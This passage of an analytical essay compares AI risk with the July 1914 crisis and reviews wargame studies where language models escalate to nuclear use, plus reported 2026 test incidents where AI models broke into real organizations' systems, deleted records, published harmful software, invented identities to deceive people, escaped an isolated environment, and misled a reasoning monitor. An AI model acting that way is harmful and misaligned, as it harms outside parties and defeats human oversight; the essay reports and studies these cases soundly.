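He revives an argument from the 1980s, when the Reagan administration's Strategic Defense Initiative aimed to shoot down Soviet missiles automatically. David Parnas, a computer scientist on the panel that studied its software, resigned because he thought the software could never be trustworthy. Engineers would have to write it without knowing how enemy missiles and decoys behaved, and they could not test it realistically before an attack. Military software usually becomes reliable because people fix it in the field. Programmers flew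 out to Navy ships by helicopter, and they left debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

Parnas gives good reasons to doubt that an army of machines would work. But a government may rely on a system that doesn't work, which is another way to lose control of it. Parnas says some people told him they knew the software could not be built but wanted to continue because the money might pay for good research. Lindsay himself expects commercial hype and fear of rivals to push armies into buying AI that few policymakers can evaluate.

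Lindsay thinks AI will work best in the dull parts of military life, such as logistics, personnel and administration, where people have already broken the work down into standard procedures. Mobilization in 1914 was also logistics, made up of timetables, lists and rehearsed routines, yet it set the deadline for the diplomats.

Some of his forecasts have aged badly. He called artificial general intelligence "still just science fiction" and joked that war at machine speed would always be ten years away. AI systems can now carry out long and difficult tasks with little supervision, so it makes less sense to treat them as tools that only make forecasts and leave the decisions to people. His point about judgment holds up better, because even a very capable adviser can't settle what a government ought to be fighting for.

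Lindsay returned to the subject of judgment in a short essay on the *Iliad*, published in *Myth, Power, and Agency* (Csernatoni, Broeders and colleagues, 2025), a collection on AI and war. Achilles stops fighting because his commander has taken a captive woman from him, and he returns in a rage because the enemy has killed his closest friend. The god of engineering gives him new armor, but it doesn't explain either decision. Lindsay concludes that the horrors of AI on the battlefield will come less from misaligned machines than from the people who use them. This fits much of what happened in July 1914, when ministers in Vienna and St. Petersburg risked a general war partly to avoid humiliation. But the example of Achilles doesn't show that misaligned machines are the smaller danger, because his armor couldn't act on its own.

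### Who gains from talk of runaway technology

Other critics object to how people talk about technology escaping control. Csernatoni and colleagues think AI seems inevitable partly because powerful people keep saying it is. In her contribution, the political theorist Elke Schwarz looks at technology executives who describe AI as humanity's salvation or doom. She argues that such talk hides the executives' own part in building the technology, deciding what it can do and making money from it. It also raises their standing, because the public turns for guidance to people who seem to understand the danger.

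Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, make a related argument about decisions to start wars, which they think existing AI could affect in two ways. An automated defense system might begin fighting without an order, or a system might advise leaders who then give the order themselves. Erskine and Miller worry that leaders will hand over their responsibility, rather than that a machine will seize it. A chatbot's fluent answer looks like the result of careful thought, so a minister may trust it too much. The minister may later treat the machine as if it could bear the blame, which lets the minister "off the moral hook".

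When Lloyd George wrote that the nations had slithered into war, he left out who had made the decisions. A future prime minister could obscure responsibility in a similar way by saying that software had recommended going to war.

Erskine and Miller also accuse AI companies of helping to create the race they complain about. In late 2024 Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each agreed to make their models available to American government agencies through defense companies. In February 2025 Google dropped its 2018 promise not to develop AI for weapons. Several of these companies justified their decisions by pointing to competition with China or other rivals. OpenAI, which wanted to train on copyrighted material, also told the American government that the race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers could use such material and American ones could not.

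A warning can be true even if it benefits the person giving it, and people with no commercial interest in AI have also warned about it. The physicist Stephen Hawking, who did not own an AI company, said in 2014 that full artificial intelligence could end the human race.

Erskine and Miller also use the kind of language they criticize. They repeatedly call AI's more direct entry into decisions about war "imminent and inevitable". They have reasons to expect it, since people already use AI systems in courts, hospitals and aircraft, and states are afraid of falling behind. Still, governments could decide otherwise, and they largely have over nuclear weapons. Erskine and Miller note that in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of any decision to use them.

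Such a promise may be worth less than it appears. Erskine and Miller warn that a president could end up approving advice without being able to understand or check it. The United States has 18 intelligence organizations, several of which barely cooperate, and each might bring the president different conclusions from its own AI systems.

In the collection by Csernatoni and colleagues, Ingvild Bode, who studies military uses of AI, argues that people and machines share in decisions when they work together. This partly answers the view that only people matter. An analyst who relies on an AI system can examine far more data, but the data often lack the context to explain why somebody did something. The analyst may also lose skills through lack of practice. A person can therefore make a decision while the system shapes what that person considers.

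Machines can also cause trouble more directly. Erskine and Miller discuss a scenario by the legal scholar Ashley Deeks in which unmanned submarines end up in a war, partly because one of them fails to recognize a warning shot. Someone would still be responsible for sending it, but identifying the people responsible would do little to help anyone stop the submarines.

### Did fatalism help to cause the war?

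If leaders believe that they can't prevent a war, they have less reason to try. Uvarov takes this argument from Christopher Clark in *Dangers of a self-fulfilling prophecy*. On this account, many governments had come to accept growing confrontation as inevitable by the spring of 1914. This relieved ministers of responsibility, because they couldn't be blamed for choosing badly if they had no choice.

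A calculation with invented numbers shows how a belief of this kind could start a war. Suppose a government values lasting peace at 100 and a war today at 40. Because its rival is getting stronger, the government values a war in three years' time at only 10. Let q be the chance that war will come later if the government waits. Waiting is then worth 100(1 − q) + 10q, or 100 − 90q, so attacking now is better if q is more than 2/3.

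A government that thinks the later war is as likely as not will wait, because waiting is worth 55. If the same government, with the same weapons and aims, were certain that the later war would come, it would attack, because waiting would be worth only 10. If it were mistaken, it would have destroyed a peace that might have lasted, and the war would still seem to show that it had been right.

The best example from July 1914 is the conversation in which Sazonov persuaded the tsar to order general mobilization. The railways and the mobilization plans did not change during it, but by the end the tsar had come to think that holding back would gain him nothing.

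The evidence for fatalism is weaker earlier in the crisis. Austria-Hungary and Germany took their most important decisions in early July, when they hoped that Russia would stay out, so they can hardly have thought a general war was certain. Moltke had wanted war since 1912, yet Germany helped to keep the peace in the winter of 1912–13. Clark also found that people often came to see the war as inevitable only after it had begun, so memoirs are a poor guide to what their writers believed in July. Fatalism probably made the last few days more dangerous, but it doesn't explain how the crisis began.

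Uvarov thinks that people who invoke 1914 today run the same risk. In September 2025 European officials told Politico that the war in Ukraine could produce a "Franz Ferdinand moment", a sudden escalation that would draw in the whole continent. He answers that European leaders still had choices after Franz Ferdinand was killed, and that expecting such a moment may help to bring it about. Predictions about AI could have a similar effect, because a company or government that is sure somebody will build a dangerous system anyway has a reason to build it first.

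Whether a comparison with 1914 encourages fatalism depends on how people use it. Kennedy had read that events dragged leaders into war, and he responded by slowing down. Warning governments that disaster will follow unless they change course gives them a reason to act, but telling them that nothing can stop it gives them an excuse not to. Mulligan thinks that leaders could have avoided disaster in 1914 if they had been brave enough to accept a defeat and had offered their rivals long-term security in return for short-term losses. A leader who is sure that war will come whatever he does has little reason to do either.

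### Munich and the other lessons of history

While Lyndon Johnson was deciding whether to send a large army to Vietnam, he wrote himself a note that read "To give in = another Munich." Senator Mike Mansfield, an old friend, told him repeatedly that Vietnam was not another Munich. *Beware of Munich* (Khong, 2021) uses the note to show how a policymaker can substitute a historical comparison for his own analysis. By treating Vietnam as another Munich, Johnson could conclude, without knowing much about Vietnam, that the stakes were enormous, that giving way would be shameful and that force would work if he used it early.

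The belief that force would work depends on the assumption that Hitler would have backed down if Britain had stood firm in 1938. The lesson of 1914 depends on the assumption that diplomats would have saved the peace if the armies had moved more slowly. Nobody can check either assumption. The two lessons also give opposite advice, since leaders learn from Munich to be firm and act early, and from July 1914 that doing so can start a world war.

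Policymakers can therefore usually find a precedent for what they already want to do. People who fear a race to build AI bring up 1914. Alex Karp, the head of the military software company Palantir, prefers the race to build the first atomic bomb, and has called the present "our Oppenheimer moment", as Erskine and Miller report. Gavin mentions a study of cyber attacks by the consulting firm Booz Allen that looked at epidemics, food safety, wildfires and the 2004 tsunami instead of wars. An official who thinks of a cyber attack as a wildfire will spend money on containing the damage, while one who thinks of it as a mobilization will worry about who moves first.

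*Another Munich crisis*, published in The Strategist, argues that reasoning by analogy has an inherent weakness, which is the same whether someone is choosing a restaurant for a date or deciding whether to invade Iraq. One reason, Khong explains, is that a comparison draws attention to what two situations have in common, so people miss the differences that matter. He says scholars have generally found that historical analogies mislead policymakers. That may be partly because a disaster like Vietnam attracts more study than a comparison that did no harm.

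The historian Ernest May and the political scientist Richard Neustadt expected policymakers to keep using analogies. Gavin recalls that they compared this to teenagers and sex, since people will do it anyway and might as well learn to do it safely. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), they advised officials to write down what is known, unclear and presumed about the present situation, then list its similarities to and differences from the past before drawing any lesson.

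The comparison between AI and 1914 works quite well. Companies and governments are competing to build more capable systems, though it is unclear whether China is racing towards superintelligence. Many people assume that whoever reaches superintelligence first will have a decisive and lasting advantage. Europe's generals assumed something similar about attacking first, and they were mostly wrong. Their mistake is a reason to check the assumption about AI before basing a strategy on it, though it doesn't show that the assumption is wrong.

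### The crises that ended peacefully

People who cite July 1914 are citing one crisis out of several. Mulligan, in *First World War*, points out that the great powers had kept the peace with each other for 44 years, from 1871. Between 1905 and 1913 they had four serious chances to start a general war:

- In 1905 Germany challenged France's growing control of Morocco. The powers held a conference at Algeciras in Spain the next year, where Germany got little support and gave way on most points.
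- In 1908 Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia, which angered Serbia and Russia. Germany demanded in March 1909 that Russia accept the annexation. Russia had recently lost a war against Japan, and it backed down.
- In 1911 Germany sent a gunboat to the Moroccan port of Agadir. After several tense months it accepted French control of Morocco in exchange for part of the French Congo.
- In 1912 and 1913 the Balkan states fought the Ottoman Empire and then each other. Austria-Hungary and Russia agreed to stand down the troops on their common border while the ambassadors negotiated in London.

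Governments had railways, alliances and mobilization plans in all four crises. Anyone who uses 1914 as evidence that people tend to lose control of complex systems should also take these crises into account.

Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 30 percent chance that complex systems tend to escape control. Suppose also that each crisis has a 30 percent chance of ending in a general war if this is true, and a 10 percent chance if it is false. These numbers are invented to illustrate how much one war can prove.

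The war of 1914 is three times as likely if the reader's suspicion is true as if it is false. Under Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, the reader multiplies the odds by three, from 3/7 to 9/7. This one war therefore raises the reader's belief from 30 percent to 56 percent, so the reader now thinks the suspicion is more likely true than not.

The reader must also account for the four peaceful crises. If systems tend to escape direction, each crisis had a 0.7 chance of ending peacefully, so the chance that all four did is 0.7⁴, or about 0.24. If systems don't tend to escape direction, each had a 0.9 chance, and the chance for all four is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. The reader therefore multiplies the odds by 0.24/0.66, or about 0.37. The odds fall from 9/7 to about 0.47, which puts the belief at 32 percent, almost where it started.

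| Evidence the reader counts | Belief that complex systems tend to escape direction |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| The war of 1914 | 56% |
| The war of 1914 and four peaceful crises | 32% |

This calculation assumes that the crises were independent, meaning that under either view, knowing how one crisis ended would not help predict how the next would end. They were not really independent, since Russia's humiliation in 1909 was one reason Sazonov refused to back down again in 1914. The earlier crises may also have ended peacefully for a shared reason, such as Russia's weakness after its defeat by Japan. If one such reason decided all four, they provide no more evidence than a single peaceful crisis, and the reader's belief should fall only to 50 percent.

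The result also depends on what counts as a crisis. If the two Balkan wars count separately, there are five peaceful outcomes instead of four, and the belief drops to 27 percent. A reader who studied the years before the First World War would then end up less worried about complex systems than when they started.

A more serious problem is that people chose July 1914 as an example because it ended in catastrophe. Someone who searched through twenty crises for one that led to a great war would almost certainly find one if each crisis had a 30 percent chance of doing so. If each had only a 10 percent chance, the search would still succeed 88 percent of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). Finding such a war is therefore barely more likely on the first view than on the second, so it multiplies the odds by about 1.1 instead of 3 and raises the belief from 30 percent to only 33 percent.

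Someone who started from a famous war and then looked back at the crises before it should be even more cautious. The war would provide roughly no evidence, because it was the reason for looking. The four peaceful crises would still count, and together they would lower the belief from 30 percent to about 14 percent. Adding the nuclear near misses would not avoid the problem, because people remember them for being frightening.

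Defenders of the comparison can reasonably reply that they may be claiming only that such systems can escape direction, not that they usually do, and that once is too often. One case is enough to show that this is possible, but historians dispute whether 1914 was such a case. The calculation isn't very reassuring either, since even on the more comfortable view each crisis has a one in ten chance of producing a world war.

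The calculation also treats all complex systems alike, but some warnings about AI concern systems that pursue aims of their own, which railways never did. Governments in July 1914 would have behaved the same way whether or not machines built a century later would try to pursue such aims. The war is therefore equally likely on both views, so the reader should multiply the odds that AI systems will pursue their own goals by one, which leaves those odds unchanged.

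This rules out using the history to reassure as well as to alarm. Germany's trains could not refuse an order, so the fact that people made the decisions in 1914 is not evidence that people will still make them when machines are far more capable and could refuse.

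## What experiments and incidents with AI systems show

Researchers cannot rerun July 1914 to find out whether the war was likely or bad luck, but they can put an AI system through a similar crisis repeatedly. Since 2023, several groups have done so with language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some less artificial evidence came in 2026, when models taking security tests broke into real computer systems.

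### Replaying 1914

In *War and Peace (WarAgent)* (Hua, Fan and colleagues, 2023), language models played eight countries in the days after the archduke's murder. Each country had a short profile covering its leaders, army, wealth, history, policy and public mood. In each round, a country could wait, mobilize, declare war, send messages, offer peace, or make and break treaties, but it had to mobilize before it could fight.

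GPT-4, the best of the three models tested, played the crisis seven times, and a world war broke out every time. In all seven runs, Austria-Hungary fought Serbia and Russia, and Germany fought Russia. France and Germany went to war in five runs, and Britain and Germany in only one.

War broke out in all seven runs, but this is weak evidence that the situation of 1914 made war almost unavoidable, because the result depended heavily on the models' instructions. The standard instructions described a virtual war game and asked each model to improve its country's chances of winning and surviving. When the researchers advised caution instead, three runs of ten rounds each produced treaties and alliances but no declarations of war. When they encouraged aggression, countries declared war in the first round.

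Hua and colleagues also tried replacing the assassination with other events. In one version, they told the models only that the day was sunny and nothing special had happened. All eight countries had mobilized by the fifth round, but none declared war in any of three runs. A naval incident between Britain and Germany led to war in one run out of three. Hua and colleagues conclude that a conflict like the First World War was bound to happen eventually, because small incidents are inevitable. Their runs give this little support, since most of those that began with something small ended without a war.

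The sunny-day runs also show what the game leaves out. Eight mobilized countries could not have stood facing each other for long in 1914, because Germany's army could not mobilize without attacking Belgium. In the game, mobilization is a yes-or-no entry on a list, and it takes every country the same time. When the researchers cut Germany's army to a third of its size, Germany still entered the war at about the same point, a result Moltke would not have expected. They list differences in the speed of mobilization among the things their model can't capture, so the game can't be used to test whether mobilization timetables caused the war.

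The models' training data also included accounts of the First World War, so the models might have been reproducing those accounts. The researchers tried to prevent this by disguising the countries, but they were still easy to recognize. Britain became Country B, France Country F and Germany Country G, and the United States kept its own name.

To test whether the models were relying on memory, the researchers retrained a weaker one, GPT-3.5, on 108 invented examples in which the war of 1914 never happened. It still produced world wars. But GPT-3.5 had played badly even before retraining, putting Britain at war with France and Serbia at war with the United States, so this result is weak evidence about GPT-4. A second test was more useful. When the models were given the real names and told to follow history, all three got the alliances almost perfectly right. When the countries were disguised,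 GPT-4 made treaties that never existed, and its runs differed from each other. GPT-4 was probably not just repeating history from memory, though it may well have guessed which war it was simulating.

### Invented crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had language models play eight countries named after colors, without re-creating any particular war. In each game, one model played all eight for 14 simulated days, choosing among 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. The prompts described these actions as having real consequences and did not mention a simulation. Each of the five models played ten games from each of three starting points: no prior events, an invasion and a cyberattack.

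The researchers scored each action, from −2 for a step that calmed things down to 60 for a nuclear one. These are the results when nothing had happened before the game began:

| Model | Violent but non-nuclear actions | Nuclear actions | Average escalation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4** | 0% | 0% | 9.8 |
| **GPT-3.5** | 2.0% | 0.21% | 20.9 |
| **Claude 2.0** | 0.03% | 0% | 4.8 |
| **Llama 2 Chat** | 2.6% | 0.20% | 4.4 |
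| **GPT-4 Base** | 5.7% | 7.1% | 19.1 |

The average score is a poor measure of danger. GPT-4 scored more than twice as high as Llama 2 Chat, although only Llama used nuclear weapons. The score adds up everything a country does, and GPT-4 took about three times as many actions, including a lot of non-violent pressure.

GPT-4 Base is GPT-4 before the extra training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. It once justified a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." The difference between the two versions suggests that developers can change this kind of behavior a great deal. However, all the models built up their armed forces even though they could have disarmed, which Rivera and colleagues call an arms race. This is evidence about how language models play a game rather than about what governments want, although it resembles losing control of a competition.

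*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which now have successors. In each of 21 games, two models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of different models met six times, and each model played itself once.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move and announced its own. Both models then chose their actions privately and at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. A model's action could differ from the one it had announced.

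At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in every one of the 21 games except the one GPT-5.2 played against itself. In about 650 choices, no model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two cases came from a rule that occasionally replaced a nuclear-level move with a more extreme one, to imitate accidents and unauthorized acts.

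The rules explain some of this. The side that escalated more gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a five-point lead won the game. A side that backed down while its opponent pressed on would automatically lose ground. A war counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out attack on the same turn, so one side could launch alone and win. A real president who did that would expect the other country's submarines to fire back. These incentives resemble the last version of the mobilization game, in which moving first is the better choice even against a peaceful rival.

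Payne suggests that training may make concessions unnatural for a model, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputations. They may also have avoided conceding because the game's rules didn't reward it. The rules can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-5.2 played the same game with much more restraint when it had plenty of time.

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time and lost every match against the other two models. When the scenario set a deadline, it used them in every game and won six of eight matches. The scenarios with deadlines also had different plots, so the deadline may not be the only cause. Still, anyone who had tested the model only without deadlines would have badly misjudged how it behaves under one. This finding bears most directly on losing control of a crisis, because the German war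 plan also imposed a deadline on an open-ended quarrel.

Some games seem to echo 1914 in other ways. In one twelve-turn game, Claude was almost four points ahead on the eleventh turn. GPT-5.2 had made a nuclear threat and not carried it out, and Claude took this as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened an all-out nuclear attack and won. Conrad had misjudged Russia in a similar way. But language models learn from a great deal of writing about strategy, much of it by people who were thinking about 1914, so a model that behaves like a character in that literature isn't independent evidence that the literature is right.

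### Whether a game predicts anything

A model that launches a nuclear war in a simulation may just be playing to win, since nobody actually dies. The same is true of people who play wargames, so they are a useful comparison.

The political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider, one of Rivera's co-authors, runs wargames with human players. Rivera's team cites her games as evidence that people in similar situations tend to be more cautious than language models and do more to calm things down. Payne also describes a 2024 experiment in which Max Lamparth and others gave language models and American national security experts the same kind of US-China crisis. The models were significantly more aggressive, and their choices depended heavily on how the researchers described the situation.

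The experts weren't risking a war either, so the lack of real stakes can't by itself explain why the models were more aggressive. But the experts had spent their careers in a world where wars kill people, and that probably made them more cautious in the game. Rivera and colleagues also mention a 2021 study that found wargames more likely to end in nuclear use when computers did more of the work. Its explanation was that players have to feel the weight of a decision. If that is right, some of the aggression may come from the format of these games rather than from anything special about language models.

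People who show restraint in a wargame may not show it in a real crisis, and a model that is aggressive in a simulation would not necessarily start a real war. These games are better evidence that a model's behavior can change sharply with its instructions, its deadline or its training. An army that relied on such a model for advice would need to know which of these changes mattered, without being able to test them in a real war.

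### Tests that turned out to be real

The games assume that a model's actions stay inside the game. In 2026 some of them didn't.

On 30 July the AI company Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during security tests. Anthropic published a longer assessment in September, which added a fourth case from January. In each test, a model had to find secret information on a target machine inside a fictional scenario.

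People made several mistakes before any model did anything wrong. The company that built the tests left them connected to the internet, but the instructions said that the models had no internet access and didn't specify which systems were off limits. Anthropic had deliberately switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, as is standard in such tests, so nothing else prevented the break-ins. Nobody noticed at the time. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), two of the affected organizations learned about the break-ins only when Anthropic told them.

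Anthropic believes none of this would have happened if the tests had been properly cut off from the internet. That explains how the models reached real systems, but not what they did once they were there, and they did not all behave alike:

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Mythos 5** | Published harmful software, which 15 outside systems installed, and got into a security company's database. | It kept stating that it was in a simulation. |
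| **An internal research model** | Broke into accounts that had nothing to do with the test. | It decided that it was on a copy of the entire internet, later realized it was not, and stopped. |
| **Claude Opus 4.7** | Attacked a company with a name like the fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records. | It recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. |
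| **An early Claude Opus 4.6** | Broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. | Anthropic had not yet studied this case in depth. |

These are limited cases of losing control of a machine. The models kept pursuing their assigned task, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide their actions or escape supervision. They did not ignore any order to stop, since nobody knew there was a reason to give one.

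Anthropic searched about 481 million other records and found nothing else as serious. Only about 2 percent of those records showed any sign of internet access, and the models in the rest had no opportunity to do the same thing, so four in 481 million would be a misleading estimate of the risk.

The model's conduct is easier to separate from human error in a case from OpenAI. On 21 July the company disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Unlike Anthropic's models, they reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw to get past a barrier that people had put in place.

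### Rerunning a decision

In July, Anthropic thought its incidents were closer to operational failures. The models had kept writing that the internet was simulated, and the company assumed they believed it. By September it had changed its mind and said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed from what they wrote.

Historians have the same trouble with Bethmann Hollweg's remark that control had been lost, but unlike them, Anthropic could rerun events. It restarted Mythos 5 from different points in the record, changed the evidence given to the model, and observed what the model did next.

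When the researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but carried on much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed single pieces of the original evidence to fresh copies of the same model, without the earlier part of the task. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. The model working on the task had apparently interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and calls the willingness to risk harm for the sake of a task recklessness.

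The internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it realized its mistake, which made it look better at first. But it usually continued when the researchers reran that moment, so its good judgment the first time was mostly luck. Nobody can rerun Petrov's night in 1983 to check how much of his good judgment was luck.

When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 situation as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and its successors, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, about 30 percent. The successors did so only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated. As with wargames, this makes it hard to predict what they would do in reality. A model that attacks in a simulation it has recognized might hold back in a real situation, or it might wrongly conclude that the real situation is simulated, as Mythos 5 seems to have done.

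Anthropic also checked whether its newer defenses would have caught the incidents. Those that block harmful actions as they happen did well. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed Mythos 5 because it also accepted the model's claim that nothing was real, much as the Kaiser had relied on Moltke's word.

### The British test

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a different kind of incident that summer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that AISI gave models internet access on purpose, so a faulty connection can't be the explanation. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* reports that models took 19 unauthorized actions across 10 of 122 test runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real software project.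 It also invented online identities to deceive people, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). None of the attempts did any real harm.

Nobody had asked the models to deceive strangers, but the testers had contributed to what happened. They had turned off the safeguards against hacking to see what the models could do at their most capable, and they had not told the models to stay off the internet. Because the tests were unusually permissive, the figure of ten runs in 122 is not an estimate of how often such things happen in ordinary use.

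The evidence was mixed, and in August AISI could not yet say when the model had understood that its actions were real, or how far it had believed it was in a fictional test. If the model was confused, clearer instructions might have prevented the behavior, but if it knew its actions were real, preventing it would take different training or stronger barriers.

The July Crisis suggests what might happen after such an incident, though nothing in it resembles the incidents themselves. If a model got out of a test and into a rival country's military network during a crisis because a contractor had connected something wrongly, officers there would see an attack and would have no way of knowing about the mistake. They might react as the tsar did to his mistaken belief about Austria-Hungary's mobilization.

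In Payne's games, too, the side that had an accident knew it was one, while its opponent saw only an attack. Each nuclear-level move had a 5 to 15 percent chance of going wrong. At 10 percent, a crisis with 20 such moves has an 88 percent chance of at least one accident (1 − 0.9²⁰). Models sometimes exploited their own accidents, on the grounds that their opponents now thought them reckless.

The incidents also provide a little evidence about losing control of a competition. Anthropic writes that safety research must advance faster than the models' abilities, and that it supports coordinated, verifiable pacing of the most advanced AI development. Few of Europe's generals before 1914 seem to have wanted everyone to slow down, whereas Anthropic, a competitor in AI, publicly says it does, although a company can easily say so while it keeps building.

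### Promises about nuclear weapons

None of these experiments put a language model in charge of real weapons, and Payne writes that nobody proposes to let one make nuclear decisions. In 2022 Britain, France and the United States said jointly that they would keep people in control of every action critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. China's 2024 agreement with the United States covers only the decision itself. Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea are not parties to either.

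In 2023 members of the US Congress also tried to put such a promise into law, introducing a bill that would have required human oversight of any decision to launch. Rivera and colleagues mention the bill as part of the debate that led to their study.

The word "informing" in the 2022 statement matters because a president who makes the final decision may still depend on AI systems to determine whether an attack is under way and predict what the enemy will do next. Rendall and colleagues worry that leaders in a crisis will rely on such systems too much, even though the systems may miss things a person would grasp intuitively and an adversary may be able to manipulate them. They accept that AI could also make decisions more rational.

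The wargames don't test this arrangement, because the models in them make all the decisions. An experiment closer to the real danger would give human players an AI adviser, a deadline and some misleading evidence, and count how often the players overruled the adviser. The Kaiser overruled Moltke about the halt at the Luxembourg border but not about the march west, because he could judge only the first question for himself.

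It is also hard to check whether a government is keeping its promise. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show how long an officer has to think before approving a launch. A government that feared being caught unprepared would want to be very sure its enemies had kept people in control, but at present it would mostly have to trust what they said.
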